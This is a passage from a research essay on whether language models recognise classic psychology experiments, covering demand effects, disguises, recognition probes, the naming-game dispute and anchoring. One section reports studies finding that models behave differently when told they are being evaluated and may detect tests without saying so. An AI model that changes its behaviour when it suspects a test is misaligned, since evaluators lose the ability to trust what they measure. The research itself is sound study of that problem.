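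Factorial surveys are another method that works with people but seems not to work with models. Each short description varies several characteristics at once, which makes it harder to tell which one the researcher cares about. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four such surveys to roughly 500 people each and to eleven language models. One survey asked how close a relationship respondents could imagine having with the person described. Human respondents gave lower ratings to people from mainly Muslim countries, while some of the models rated Syrians above Poles or Ukrainians.

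Weeber and colleagues attribute this to socially desirable behaviour learned in the later stages of training, and the effect was especially strong in models trained to follow instructions. But that training may have taught the models to rate these groups favourably wherever they appear. If so, the ratings didn't depend on the models detecting the purpose of the survey, and hiding it would make no difference.

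### When a warning removes the effect

Telling a model about a test can also make an effect disappear. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user asked for the most accurate number, but also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Many models' estimates tended to land on the side that helped the good cause.

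Betley and colleagues then added a sentence to the start of the prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. This greatly reduced the bias in almost every model they tried. The bias fell nearly to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 and became negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose estimates now tended to favour the bad cause.

The warning didn't specify a correct answer, but a model could easily guess that an evaluation would penalise bias. Gemini's overcorrection is like the one Orne suspected in people. A study that announced its purpose could therefore miss a bias that the model shows in ordinary use. With gpt-oss on the Asch task, it could find conformity that the model doesn't otherwise show.

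Even without a warning, a model may detect a test and not mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this in the internal activity of six open-weight models. They measured how the activity differed between prompts about talking to a real user and prompts about talking to an AI evaluator, then checked whether that difference could separate ordinary conversations from questions in an honesty test. In every model, at the best layer, it ranked a random pair of prompts correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written responses to the honesty test gave no sign that the model had detected a test.

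The internal signal may partly reflect the difference in style between chat messages and test questions, rather than anything like a belief about being tested. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activity of four of the models towards the evaluation side, three of them became more likely to write about being evaluated. Researchers therefore can't assume that a condition is blind just because the model never mentions an experiment. This matters less in Bose's conformity experiment, because gpt-oss didn't conform in the unlabelled Asch task, whether or not it recognised the task.

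### People who know the hypothesis

Telling human participants the purpose of a study usually has a small effect. Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news stories from sources that were friendly or unfriendly to their political party. The researchers told some participants nothing about the purpose and gave others a hint or the full hypothesis. On average, this information didn't change the experimental effects.

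Their study also included something close to a wrong-label test. They told some participants to expect that people would prefer friendly news sources, and others to expect that people would prefer critical ones. This shifted participants' beliefs about the hypothesis in the direction they were told, but not their choices of news story. Demand effects appeared only among Mechanical Turk workers who were offered a $0.25 bonus for supporting the hypothesis. The bonus had no effect in a more representative sample. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, it increased the effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment about support for military action against another country.

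Inattention probably explains part of this. In the news experiment, telling participants the hypothesis raised the share who could later identify it by only 19 percentage points. If the statement informs one person in five, and each of them becomes 20 points more likely to give the expected answer, the average rises by only 4 points, which is easy to miss. The results are therefore better evidence about typical online studies than about how attentive people respond to learning the hypothesis.

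More recently, *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with 2,254 participants. The tasks were a game about sharing money, a moral dilemma and an exercise meant to change attitudes towards a group. Learning the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study, but there was no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

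Other research does find an effect. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* combined 252 results from 52 studies that gave participants explicit cues. On average, the cues shifted responses towards the hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), though results varied considerably. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) pushed participants strongly in both directions and never removed or reversed a real effect. But in the larger online samples, the pressure sometimes created an apparent effect where there was none.

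For a choice that splits people evenly between two options, 0.21 standard deviations is about 10 percentage points, while naming the framing experiment changed gpt-oss's framing effect by about 60 points. The comparison is rough because most of the human studies revealed a hypothesis and Bose revealed a famous name. A person who hears the name "Asch" may know nothing about the experiment, but a language model was almost certainly trained on text about it. A model also processes the whole prompt, so it is less likely than an online participant to miss the cue. However, the same name had no effect on the two Llama models, so neither knowledge of the experiment nor attention to the prompt can be enough on its own.

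de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, turned deliberate pressure into a way of checking results. They push participants first towards one answer and then towards the other, and use the two results as bounds on what participants would do without any pressure. Across 11 classic tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, narrow enough for most conclusions to survive. The same check would be cheap to run on a language model, but it may be much less reassuring. In gpt-oss, the name alone moved the framing effect from almost nothing to more than the human level, and adding the sceptical persona reversed it.

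## Can an experiment be disguised from the model?

A model may recognise an experiment even in a blind condition, and Bose didn't test whether the models could identify the unlabelled tasks. Other researchers have tried stronger disguises and ways of checking whether a disguise works.

### Ways to hide the paradigm

The simplest disguise, which Bose used, is to remove the paradigm's vocabulary. The task stays the same, which makes the results easy to compare, but the model might still recognize the experiment from other features that also stay the same.

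A cover story gives the subject a different explanation of the experiment's purpose. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) studies how people write when they are warned about AI detection, but it tells its volunteers that the study is about how people use AI writing tools, which is true but broader than the real hypothesis.

Researchers usually disguise an experiment from a language model by changing the story within the task. *FAIRGAME* (2025) disguised the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. In the disguised version, the survivors of a plane crash decide whether to hunt together, and the prompt describes consequences such as starvation instead of listing points. The models cooperated about as much as in the original version, and when asked, they identified the story as a Prisoner's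 Dilemma. The new story may also have changed the incentives. If a player who refuses to hunt will starve, cooperation may be the best choice whether or not the model recognises the game.

A third method is to change how the model answers. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, recommend open-ended answers where possible, because rating scales and multiple-choice options may trigger memories of the training text or reveal the purpose of the study. They tested four models on five decisions, such as how much money to share with another player, and found that replacing a free choice of number with 21 options significantly changed the answers in 55% of the comparisons. This is evidence that format matters, but it doesn't show that open-ended answers disguise an experiment, because restricting the options could change the answers without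 helping the model to recognise anything. Some tasks also need fixed options. Wang and colleagues point out that the Linda problem requires one option to include the other.

The most thorough disguise is to leave the key information out of the prompt and let the model learn it in conversation. For example, instead of telling the model that ten people chose answer B, the researcher can have it talk to other agents who favour B. This removes the sentence that reveals the experiment, but it also changes what the model knows and when it learns it.

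### Asking the model what the study tests

After disguising an experiment, the researcher should check whether the disguise worked. *Can Humans Detect AI?* does this by asking participants at the end what they think the study was about. With a language model, the researcher can ask a fresh copy that has seen only the experimental prompt, so the question can't affect the answers in the experiment.

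In *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a recognition probe like this to audit published simulations in which language models play the members of a society. They could evaluate 34 of the 42 papers they collected. They showed the prompts to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each one to infer the user's intention, say whether the prompt replicated a social experiment, and name the phenomenon under study. Human annotators counted an answer as correct only if it named the phenomenon and described how it works.

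On average, the models inferred the purpose in 47.6% of cases, ranging from about 38% for Llama 4 Scout to 53% for GPT-4o and Qwen3. Results varied widely between simulations. Ten were recognised by all five models, and about a third were recognised by none. Recognition therefore seems to depend more on the design of the simulation than on which of these models is tested.

The probe gives a strong hint, because it mentions social experiments and asks which phenomenon the user is studying. Without that hint, a model might never have considered whether it was in an experiment. A more neutral question, such as what the task is for, would come closer to showing what the model infers unprompted. Asking the model the same question about ordinary prompts would also help. If it said that a real request for help with a team decision was a conformity experiment, its correct answers about real experiments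 would be weaker evidence that it can recognize them.

### Redesigning the simulations

Zhou and colleagues also reran five of the simulations with changes meant to correct their flaws. One of these simulations tests social balance, the theory that relationships among three people settle into stable patterns. All three may be friends, two friends may share an enemy, or all three may be enemies. In the original simulation, each agent was told how the other two felt about each other, then asked how it would change its own relationships. All five models in the audit identified the theory from this prompt.

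In the rerun, Llama 3 70B played all three agents, starting from each of the 64 possible combinations of likes and dislikes. With the original prompt, 60.7% of the resulting relationships were balanced, compared with 34.4% in the redesigned version. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models produce balance when the prompt gives them a theoretical template, but don't naturally tend toward it.

However, the redesign changed several things at once:

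- Each agent received a name, a personality and its own evolving picture of the group.
- The agents described their feelings in their own words, and a program classified the descriptions as positive or negative.
- The agents no longer read how the others felt about each other, and had to infer it from five rounds of group conversation.

Zhou and colleagues ran an ablation, adding or removing the changes to see what each contributed. Letting the agents describe their feelings made almost no difference by itself, so errors by the program that classified the descriptions probably don't explain the fall in balance. The personalities reduced balance by 14%, and the change meant to keep the agents unaware of the theory reduced it by 26%.

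These two figures are hard to interpret. The whole redesign lowered balance by 26.3 percentage points, so the two reductions can't be separate effects that add up to the total. Zhou and colleagues describe the variants as incremental, so the 26% may be the cumulative reduction after all the changes. In that case, the last change contributed only about 12 points.

Even the larger figure wouldn't measure recognition alone, because the change that hid the theory also hid facts an agent needs to balance its relationships. Without the information that its friend dislikes someone, an agent has no reason to dislike that person too, whether or not its training data covered social balance. The better evidence for recognition is that the theory often came up in the reasoning of agents given the original prompt. To isolate the effect of recognition, a researcher could hold the conversation first and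 then state everyone's feelings in ordinary language, so that the agents had the same facts in a less recognisable form.

The redesigned groups were still balanced much more often than groups with random relationships would be. If balance requires both members of each pair to feel the same way, only 5 of the 64 possible combinations are balanced, or about 8%.

A rerun of a study of herd behaviour has a similar problem. The original prompt listed how many others had chosen each answer to a question. In the new version, GPT-4o mini discussed the question with agents that favoured a particular answer, and it switched to their answer less often. The model may have been less aware of the experiment, but it also no longer had an exact count of the majority, and it could now judge the other agents' arguments.

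Hiding the key information doesn't always weaken the human-like result. In a simulation of a growing social network, newcomers originally chose whom to befriend using a prompt that listed how many friends everyone had. Zhou and colleagues replaced the numbers with short conversations. The resulting network had a few very popular members and many with few friends, and it matched Twitter data better than the original network had. The agents couldn't have been following the textbook rule that newcomers choose whoever has the most friends, because they didn't know the numbers. They presumably favoured those who made a good impression, which can produce a similar network.

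The other two reruns test the effect of instructions rather than disguise. In one, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias when they heard fake news. Removing that instruction cut the share who believed the news from 56.1% to 32.8%. In the other, agents passed a message along a chain, and the message changed faster when the prompt no longer told them to be accurate. A model can follow instructions like these without recognising that it is in an experiment.

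### The dispute over the naming game

The most direct debate about what recognition proves concerns the naming game, which models how a population comes to agree on a convention. In each round, a program pairs two agents at random and each picks a word from the same list. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) uses this game with agents that remember only their recent rounds, including both players' choices and whether they matched, and that can't see what the whole population is doing.

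Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli reported in 2025 that populations of language models playing this game came to agree on one word without central direction. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, replied that the models might be reproducing descriptions of such games from their training data. They gave the prompt to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the prompt resembled any model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally.

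Most of the models recognised the game as a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and identified repeating a successful choice as the best move. They were less successful at predicting that the game would converge on one choice. In the example that Barrie and Törnberg print, GPT-4.1 mentioned the formation of social conventions but didn't identify the naming game specifically.

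Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the results can't distinguish agents that form conventions as people do from agents that reproduce what they know about these games. They doubt that a disguise would help, because replacing the words with unusual symbols leaves the structure of the game intact. One solution would be to invent a new game, but it would have to be a useful model of human behaviour. They add that experiments on people have a similar problem, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the predicted outcome in coordination games.

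Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that knowing the game would not be enough to produce their results. The options are interchangeable, so a model could not learn from the literature which word a population should choose. When asked whether they were playing against one person or a population, every model also wrongly answered one person in all five attempts. The prompt implies that answer, but most research on the naming game involves populations, so the models don't seem to have been relying on that research.

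The strategy the models recommended would also have prevented the whole population from agreeing. Suppose A and B match on one word while C and D match on another. If all four keep repeating the word that worked, they will never agree when the program mixes the pairs. To reach a consensus, some agents have to give up a successful word when they meet partners who use a different one.

Three other results count against the idea that the agents were following a memorised script. Small groups of agents that always used a different word could overturn an established convention, whereas agents reciting a fixed outcome should have ignored them. Some populations of Llama 3.1 70B agents switched conventions without such a group. Populations also favoured certain words although individual agents had shown no preference when tested alone, and the strength and direction of this bias depended on the model.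 Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that recognising a game doesn't prove that a model uses outside knowledge to play it, because the prompt alone may determine its choices.

The reply makes it very unlikely that the agents recalled a particular outcome, but it is a weaker argument against the possibility that each agent learned its general strategy from text about coordination games. Agents that had all learned to choose whatever their recent partners chose could converge, follow a determined minority and turn a slight preference into a strong one. The pattern in the population would still result from their interactions, but we couldn't tell from it where their strategy came from. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that a model might infer from prior knowledge that repeating a success is sensible, but say this would not undermine their claim that the population's pattern is a real product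 of the interactions.

Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation makes agreement trivial, because its code removes the other words from an agent's list after a match. Flint Ashery and colleagues reply that this is a standard rule of the game and explains how a pair agrees, but not how a whole population does.

They are more worried about games with a famous human result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People often reject low offers even though accepting would earn them more. In informal tests in early 2024, most models cited the existing literature as the basis for their choices in this game. The classic judgement tasks are closer to the ultimatum game than to the naming game because they too have a well-known human answer.

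### Does recognition when asked affect behaviour?

A model that can name an experiment when asked knows about it, but may not have used that knowledge until it was asked. Similarly, people can often identify a familiar tune when asked, even if they had paid no attention to it until then.

In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) directly compared recognition with behaviour by having models take part in reconstructed experiments and then asking them whether they recognised the source. One experiment was Joshua Knobe's study of side effects, which found that people tend to call a harmful side effect intentional but not a beneficial one. Another was the trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the amount is multiplied, and the second player decides how much to return. The agreement score below runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that the model's data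 and the human data support the same conclusion.

| Experiment | Model | Recognised the source | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 |
| Side effects | gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 0.997 |
| Trust game | DeepSeek V3.2 | 95% | 0.293 |
| Trust game | gpt-oss-120B | 65% | 0.353 |

The model gpt-oss reproduced the side-effect result almost perfectly, even though it rarely identified the study. Both models usually identified the trust game but failed to reproduce the human result. In tests on four models, rewording the materials or removing names lowered the agreement score by at most 0.052.

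This is good evidence that being able to name an experiment isn't enough to make a model reproduce its result. The side-effect result is weaker evidence that recognition is unnecessary, since gpt-oss could have learned how people judge such cases without being able to name Knobe or his paradigm. The comparison also covers only two models and two experiments. A closer test would compare how the same model played the trust game in runs where it recognised the game and runs where it didn't.

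Recognition probes are more informative when researchers also compare the model's behaviour with and without the experiment named in the prompt. If the model can identify the unnamed task when asked, but changes its behaviour only when the prompt names the experiment, then being able to recognise the task isn't enough to produce the effect. If naming the experiment makes no difference, the probe helps show whether the model could have recognised it without the name. The probe's timing also matters, because a model questioned in the same conversation after giving its answers might work out the experiment's purpose from them.

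### Hiding the design can create a new problem

Psychologists usually show each participant only one version of a task, so that participants can't tell what the experimenter is varying. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2025) found that showing a language model only one version can change more than the researcher intends.

They asked GPT-4o mini to play a customer in a grocery shop and decide whether to buy a product. They tested 40 products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. Each prompt gave one price and didn't mention that the price varied. They also put the questions to about 1,000 people, who each saw all 40 products at randomly chosen prices.

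People bought less as prices rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell, even after Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. To find out why, they had the model fill in details missing from the prompt. When the price was higher, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, higher prices for competing products and a longer shelf life for the item. The price was meant to be the only difference between conditions, but the situation the model simulated changed in other ways too.

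Random assignment prevents much of this confounding with people, because a participant's past purchases are fixed before the price appears. A simulated customer has only the past that the model infers from the prompt, which includes the price. In ordinary shopping data, a high price usually means that competing products are expensive too, so it is reasonable for the model to infer this, but the experiment then doesn't measure the effect of price alone.

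The difference can be written in symbols. Let *D* be the price, *Y* the decision to buy and *u* the background conditions. If someone merely observes the price, the probability of a purchase is

P(*Y* | *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *D*, *u*) × P(*u* | *D*)

where the sum is over all possible background conditions. If an experimenter sets the price at random, it is

P(*Y* | do(*D*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *D*, *u*) × P(*u*)

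In the second equation, the price no longer provides information about the background. Suppose a drink costs $12, and a customer will buy it with probability 0.5 if competing drinks are expensive but only 0.1 if they are cheap. If both situations are equally common and the price is set at random, the probability of a purchase is 0.3. But if the high price raises the model's probability that competing drinks are expensive to 0.9, the probability of a purchase becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46.

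Gui and Toubia call a way of writing prompts ambiguous if it produces the same prompt for two questions with different correct answers. Here, the question could be what customers do when they happen to see a price of $12, or what they would do if an experimenter set the price at $12. No model, however capable, can answer both correctly with one response.

Specifying the background by adding demographic details helped but didn't solve the problem. When Gui and Toubia also fixed the price of a competing drink at $8.26, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than that. Real customers are less consistent, partly because many don't check the other price. Mentioning a detail can make it seem more important than it would be in a shop.

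Adding more details eventually made the predictions worse. With 14 demographic variables, the model's purchase probabilities differed from those of another human sample by an average of 0.225. Adding a measure of how readily each person spends money reduced the error to 0.097, but with all 30 variables it rose to 0.193.

Gui and Toubia therefore recommend telling the model about the design. Their revised prompt says that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by 1% to over 60%. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, including versions they fine-tuned on some of the human answers and tested on other kinds of product.

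| GPT-4o mini | Design hidden | Design revealed |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Trained and tested with the same type of prompt | 0.134 | 0.113 |

The revised prompt revealed the design, but it also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers' behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from the new role. Without further training, the average error was still 0.397, which is very large for a probability.

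The new role also makes the method less suitable for studying how a model itself makes decisions. A company forecasting sales is happy for the model to use everything it has read about how people respond to prices, but a psychologist testing whether the model shares a human strategy needs to rule out that its answers come from such reading.

The underlying problem can still affect psychological tasks. A model might imagine a more serious outbreak when a framing problem describes deaths than when it describes lives saved. Researchers can check for this as Gui and Toubia did, by asking fresh copies of the model to fill in the missing background for each version. If the answers differ, researchers could state in the prompt that the relevant conditions are the same, without mentioning the expected effect. That statement might reveal the experiment, so they would need to repeat the recognition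 probe on the new prompt.

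## Is anchoring in language models copied from the literature?

In Gui and Toubia's simulated shop, changing one price in the prompt also changed the model's assumptions about the rest of the scenario. Anchoring experiments depend on a similar influence. The researcher mentions a number, called the anchor, and measures how far it pulls a later estimate.

### Measuring the pull

In the best-known version, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for people who got a 10 and 45% for people who got a 65. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to people starting from the anchor and adjusting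 too little.

The anchoring index expresses the effect as a share of the distance between the anchors:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index here is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual range for people as 0.4 to 0.6.

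A language model's answers to the original question would depend on how it arrives at them.

| How the model answers | After 10 | After 65 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls the published medians | 25% | 45% | 0.36 |
| Copies the anchor | 10% | 65% | 1 |
| Knows the true figure, about 28% | 28% | 28% | 0 |
| Treats the anchor as evidence | Between its own guess and 10% | Between its own guess and 65% | 0 to 1, depending on the source |

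If a model treats anchors as evidence, its estimates should move towards a number from a reference book but not towards one from a wheel of fortune. If it is recalling the study, the effect should not appear on questions that weren't in the study, such as the weight of a pelican. If it is acting out the experiment, its estimates could move part of the way towards the anchor on any question, but naming the experiment should strengthen the effect.

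The original question can't separate recall from a shared human strategy, because both predict an index of about 0.36. Researchers therefore need other questions.

### Known facts and invented quantities

Bose's anchoring experiment, part of PsyAgentBench, used general-knowledge questions and questions about invented quantities, such as the price of a made-up commodity. The table shows gpt-oss-120B's median anchoring index in each condition, based on 150 to 160 items per cell. Bose's benchmark for people is about 0.49.

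| Questions | Persona | Blind | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | None, warm or sceptical | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Invented quantities | None | 0.951 | 1.010 |
| Invented quantities | Warm | 0.955 | 1.005 |
| Invented quantities | Sceptical | 0.901 | 0.980 |

If the model had been recalling the published results, its anchoring index on the general-knowledge questions would have been moderate, but it was zero. Acting out the expected result also poorly explains the model's anchoring, because naming the experiment never raised the index by more than 0.08, although it raised the same model's framing effect from almost nothing to above the human level.

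The median would be exactly zero even if the anchors had changed the answers on 40% of the general-knowledge items, so it doesn't show that the anchors had no effect on any item.

The high index on invented quantities may reflect a strong bias that the model's knowledge normally hides, so that it repeats whatever number it has just processed when it has no answer of its own. It may instead reflect a sensible use of the only number in the prompt. Bose gives the two readings equal weight and points out that the model did not show the intermediate pattern found in people, who can know something about a quantity and still rely partly on the anchor. Testing for that pattern would require questions on which the model has partial knowledge, and Bose hasn't run them yet.

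The model didn't always repeat the anchor. On 3% to 4% of the invented items, it gave an estimate many orders of magnitude higher than an implausibly small anchor, so it evidently had some prior over plausible values even for things that don't exist.

An older experiment suggests that the lack of other information matters. In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) had GPT-3 estimate the length of random strings of 40 to 60 symbols. They chose this quantity because GPT-3 couldn't have found it in its training data. The prompt was a few lines of computer code, which in the simplest version began by setting a variable to a small number (10 to 29) or a large one (71 to 90). GPT-3's average estimate was 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. In three other versions, estimates were slightly lower after large numbers, with the biggest gap being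 45.8 after small numbers and 42.0 after large ones. Calculated from averages instead of medians, the index was between −0.06 and 0.

These strings were as new to the model as Bose's commodities, but the index was near 0 instead of near 1. The prompt contained the string itself, which gave GPT-3 better evidence of the length than the anchor did. The comparison is loose because the models and formats differ, and because GPT-3 was never asked whether the length was above or below the anchor, as people usually are in anchoring experiments.

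### Is the number worth following?

Some studies use anchors that a careful person would take into account. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, found that the stronger GPT models consistently shifted their answers towards numerical hints. But according to Huang and colleagues, the hints included expert opinions, and moving towards an expert's figure isn't obviously a bias.

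Huang and colleagues wrote 100 new questions with the help of DeepSeek-R1. Sixty used the standard two steps. One, for example, asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The other 40 began with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." For five of the eleven models tested, the table shows the share of questions on which each model counted as anchored.

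| Model | Comparison with the anchor | Irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, with thinking | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The two columns use different questions and thresholds, so the gap between them means little for any single model. The trend down each column is more informative. From the smallest model to the strongest ones, the effect of irrelevant numbers falls by more than three quarters, while the effect of comparison questions falls by about a third. We would expect this if stronger models were better at ignoring numbers that carry no information. The number in a comparison question can carry information, since asking whether Norway has more than 2,500 fjords suggests that 2,500 is a reasonable figure.

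The questions were new, so the models can't have recalled published estimates for them. However, the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary questions, since Huang and colleagues kept only questions that common models didn't know the answer to. Their measures also ignore direction, so an estimate that moved away from the anchor could count as anchored.

Another of their results is harder to explain as sensible use of information. If a model follows the anchor only because it has nothing better to use, helpful background facts should weaken the effect. Huang and colleagues gave such facts to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the share of anchored questions rose in three of the four comparisons. The largest rise was in Llama with irrelevant numbers, from 29.0% to 62.2%. The added text could have moved the estimates by itself, so this is only moderate evidence against the information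 account, and it comes from two small models.

A cleaner test attributes the same number to sources of different reliability. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, included this test in an experiment on recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. If the true value is 300, for example, the anchors are 200 and 450, and the prompt attributes them either to an unrelated random-number generator or to a reliable reference source. A model that copies numbers should follow anchors from either source, while one that uses them as evidence should follow only those from the reference source. Jhang notes that a model that has already learned the answer may reasonably ignore both sources, so the test works only on questions the model can't answer with confidence.

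The way a researcher delivers the anchor is one of many choices that could affect the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) set up 2,430 versions of one anchoring study to show how such choices can lead to different conclusions. The versions combined nine models with different system prompts, anchor distances, ways of delivering the anchor, questions and rules for outliers. A single anchoring index from a single prompt is therefore weak evidence about a model in general.

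### The original question beside new ones

If models copy anchoring from the literature, the question about African countries should produce stronger anchoring than similar questions. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, gave it to six small open models but left it out of the summary results because it was probably in their training data. The other questions had the same form but asked about Asian, South American, English-speaking, French-speaking and EU countries.

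Valencia-Clavijo didn't sample answers from the models. The method computes the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and takes the average:

expected estimate = Σ *i* × *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the answer *i*%. The last column of the table averages the shifts reported for the five new questions with the same anchors, 10 and 65.

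| | Original, after 10 | Original, after 65 | Shift on original | Average shift on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (medians) | 25 | 45 | 20 | |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 25.7 | 52.5 | 26.8 | 24.1 |
| Falcon 1B | 38.0 | 49.8 | 11.9 | 20.7 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32.1 | 42.5 | 10.5 | 7.8 |
| Phi-2 | 24.5 | 34.0 | 9.5 | 6.1 |
| GPT-2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 4.9 | 11.1 |

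None of the models reproduced both human medians. Four models shifted more on the original question than on the new versions and two shifted less, but the differences were modest except in Llama 2. Llama 2 shifted by 62.8 points on the original question, more than on any of the ten new versions, five of which used other anchors. Familiarity with the question might have contributed to this larger shift, but Llama 2's estimates of 0.1% and 63% are far from the published ones.

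This counts against simple recall, with two reservations. The expected estimate is an average, so it could differ from 25% even if the model gave extra probability to exactly 25%. The new questions are also a weak control for paradigm knowledge, because they are so similar to the original that a model could easily apply what it had learned about the original to them.

Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to each answer's probability. The prompt has four parts: the scene, the comparison, the request for an estimate, and the number itself. The method adds the number to every combination of the other three parts and averages the change:

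β = (1/8) Σ [*v*(*S* with anchor) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *S* runs over the eight combinations, and *v* is the log-probability of a given answer. Valencia-Clavijo then averaged β over all 101 answers and compared the high anchor with the low one. On the original question, the high anchor's average contribution in Gemma was 1.78 larger than the low anchor's, which corresponds to multiplying a probability by about six. In GPT-Neo it was 0.35 smaller, even though the high anchor raised that model's estimate.

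The mismatch in GPT-Neo is less surprising given that the estimate depends only on the relative probabilities of the 101 answers. If a number made all of them twice as likely, the average β would go up but the estimate would stay the same. The average β therefore reflects whether the number makes percentages in general more likely, and it can't show whether the model was recalling, copying or weighing evidence.

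Comparing anchoring with other biases gives another reason to doubt that models copy it from the literature. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested several biases in seven models, and only anchoring consistently went in the human direction. The others went the opposite way in every model, with a single exception. Psychology texts describe all the famous biases, so copying should have produced more than one of them. But, as with sunk costs, models may have learned from those texts to avoid most of the biases, and anchoring may be harder to avoid.

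More deliberation didn't reduce anchoring in that study. Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering lowered anchoring slightly on all five questions, but with so few questions the drop fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

### Following the anchor through the network

As a model processes a prompt, it computes a set of intermediate numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a prompt and then on a corrupted version of it. They then repeat the corrupted run, replacing one activation with its value from the original run. If this brings back the original answer, the activation carried information that the answer depended on.

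Huang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with ten questions that had already shown anchoring. The anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had a clear influence only before the middle of the model's 32 layers, and that influence was no greater than that of the question's subject. The researchers concluded that anchoring is shallow.

Ten questions is a small sample, and the pattern may not be specific to anchoring. The model produces its answer at the last position in the prompt, so information from earlier words has to move there at some point. After that, restoring an earlier word's activation makes little difference. Almost any word that affects the answer could therefore look shallow by this measure, whether or not the model is recalling a study.

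In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used more questions and traced the connections between components. They took 100 questions from a collection of anchoring studies on people and gave each one nine answer options, including the correct answer and both anchors. In one question, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49. A sentence about a slot machine supplied the anchor. In the control prompt, the number was replaced with a string of Xs of the same length in tokens.

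Low anchors lowered the expected answer and high anchors raised it in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both before and after instruction training. Adding the two shifts gives a rough index of 0.34 for the instruction-trained Qwen, 0.25 for the original Qwen, and 0.08 to 0.09 for the two Llamas.

To trace the effect, Owusu and colleagues needed a single number to explain. They used

*m* = score of the correct option − score of the anchor option

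where the scores are the model's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. A drop in *m* means that the anchor has become a stronger competitor. They then estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the drop and ranked the connections.

To check the ranking, they ran the control prompt, kept the top-ranked connections as they were, and replaced the activity in all the others with activity from the anchored prompt. The measure of success is called faithfulness:

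faithfulness = (*m* with the top connections kept − *m* anchored) / (*m* control − *m* anchored)

A value of 1 means that protecting those connections removed the anchor's entire effect. In the original Qwen, the top 5% of connections scored 0.92 for low anchors and 1.00 for high ones. In the instruction-trained Llama, they scored 0.41 and 0.86, respectively. Random sets of the same size scored about zero. Averaged over sets of different sizes, the best ranking method scored between 0.915 and 0.971 in every model, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for random sets.

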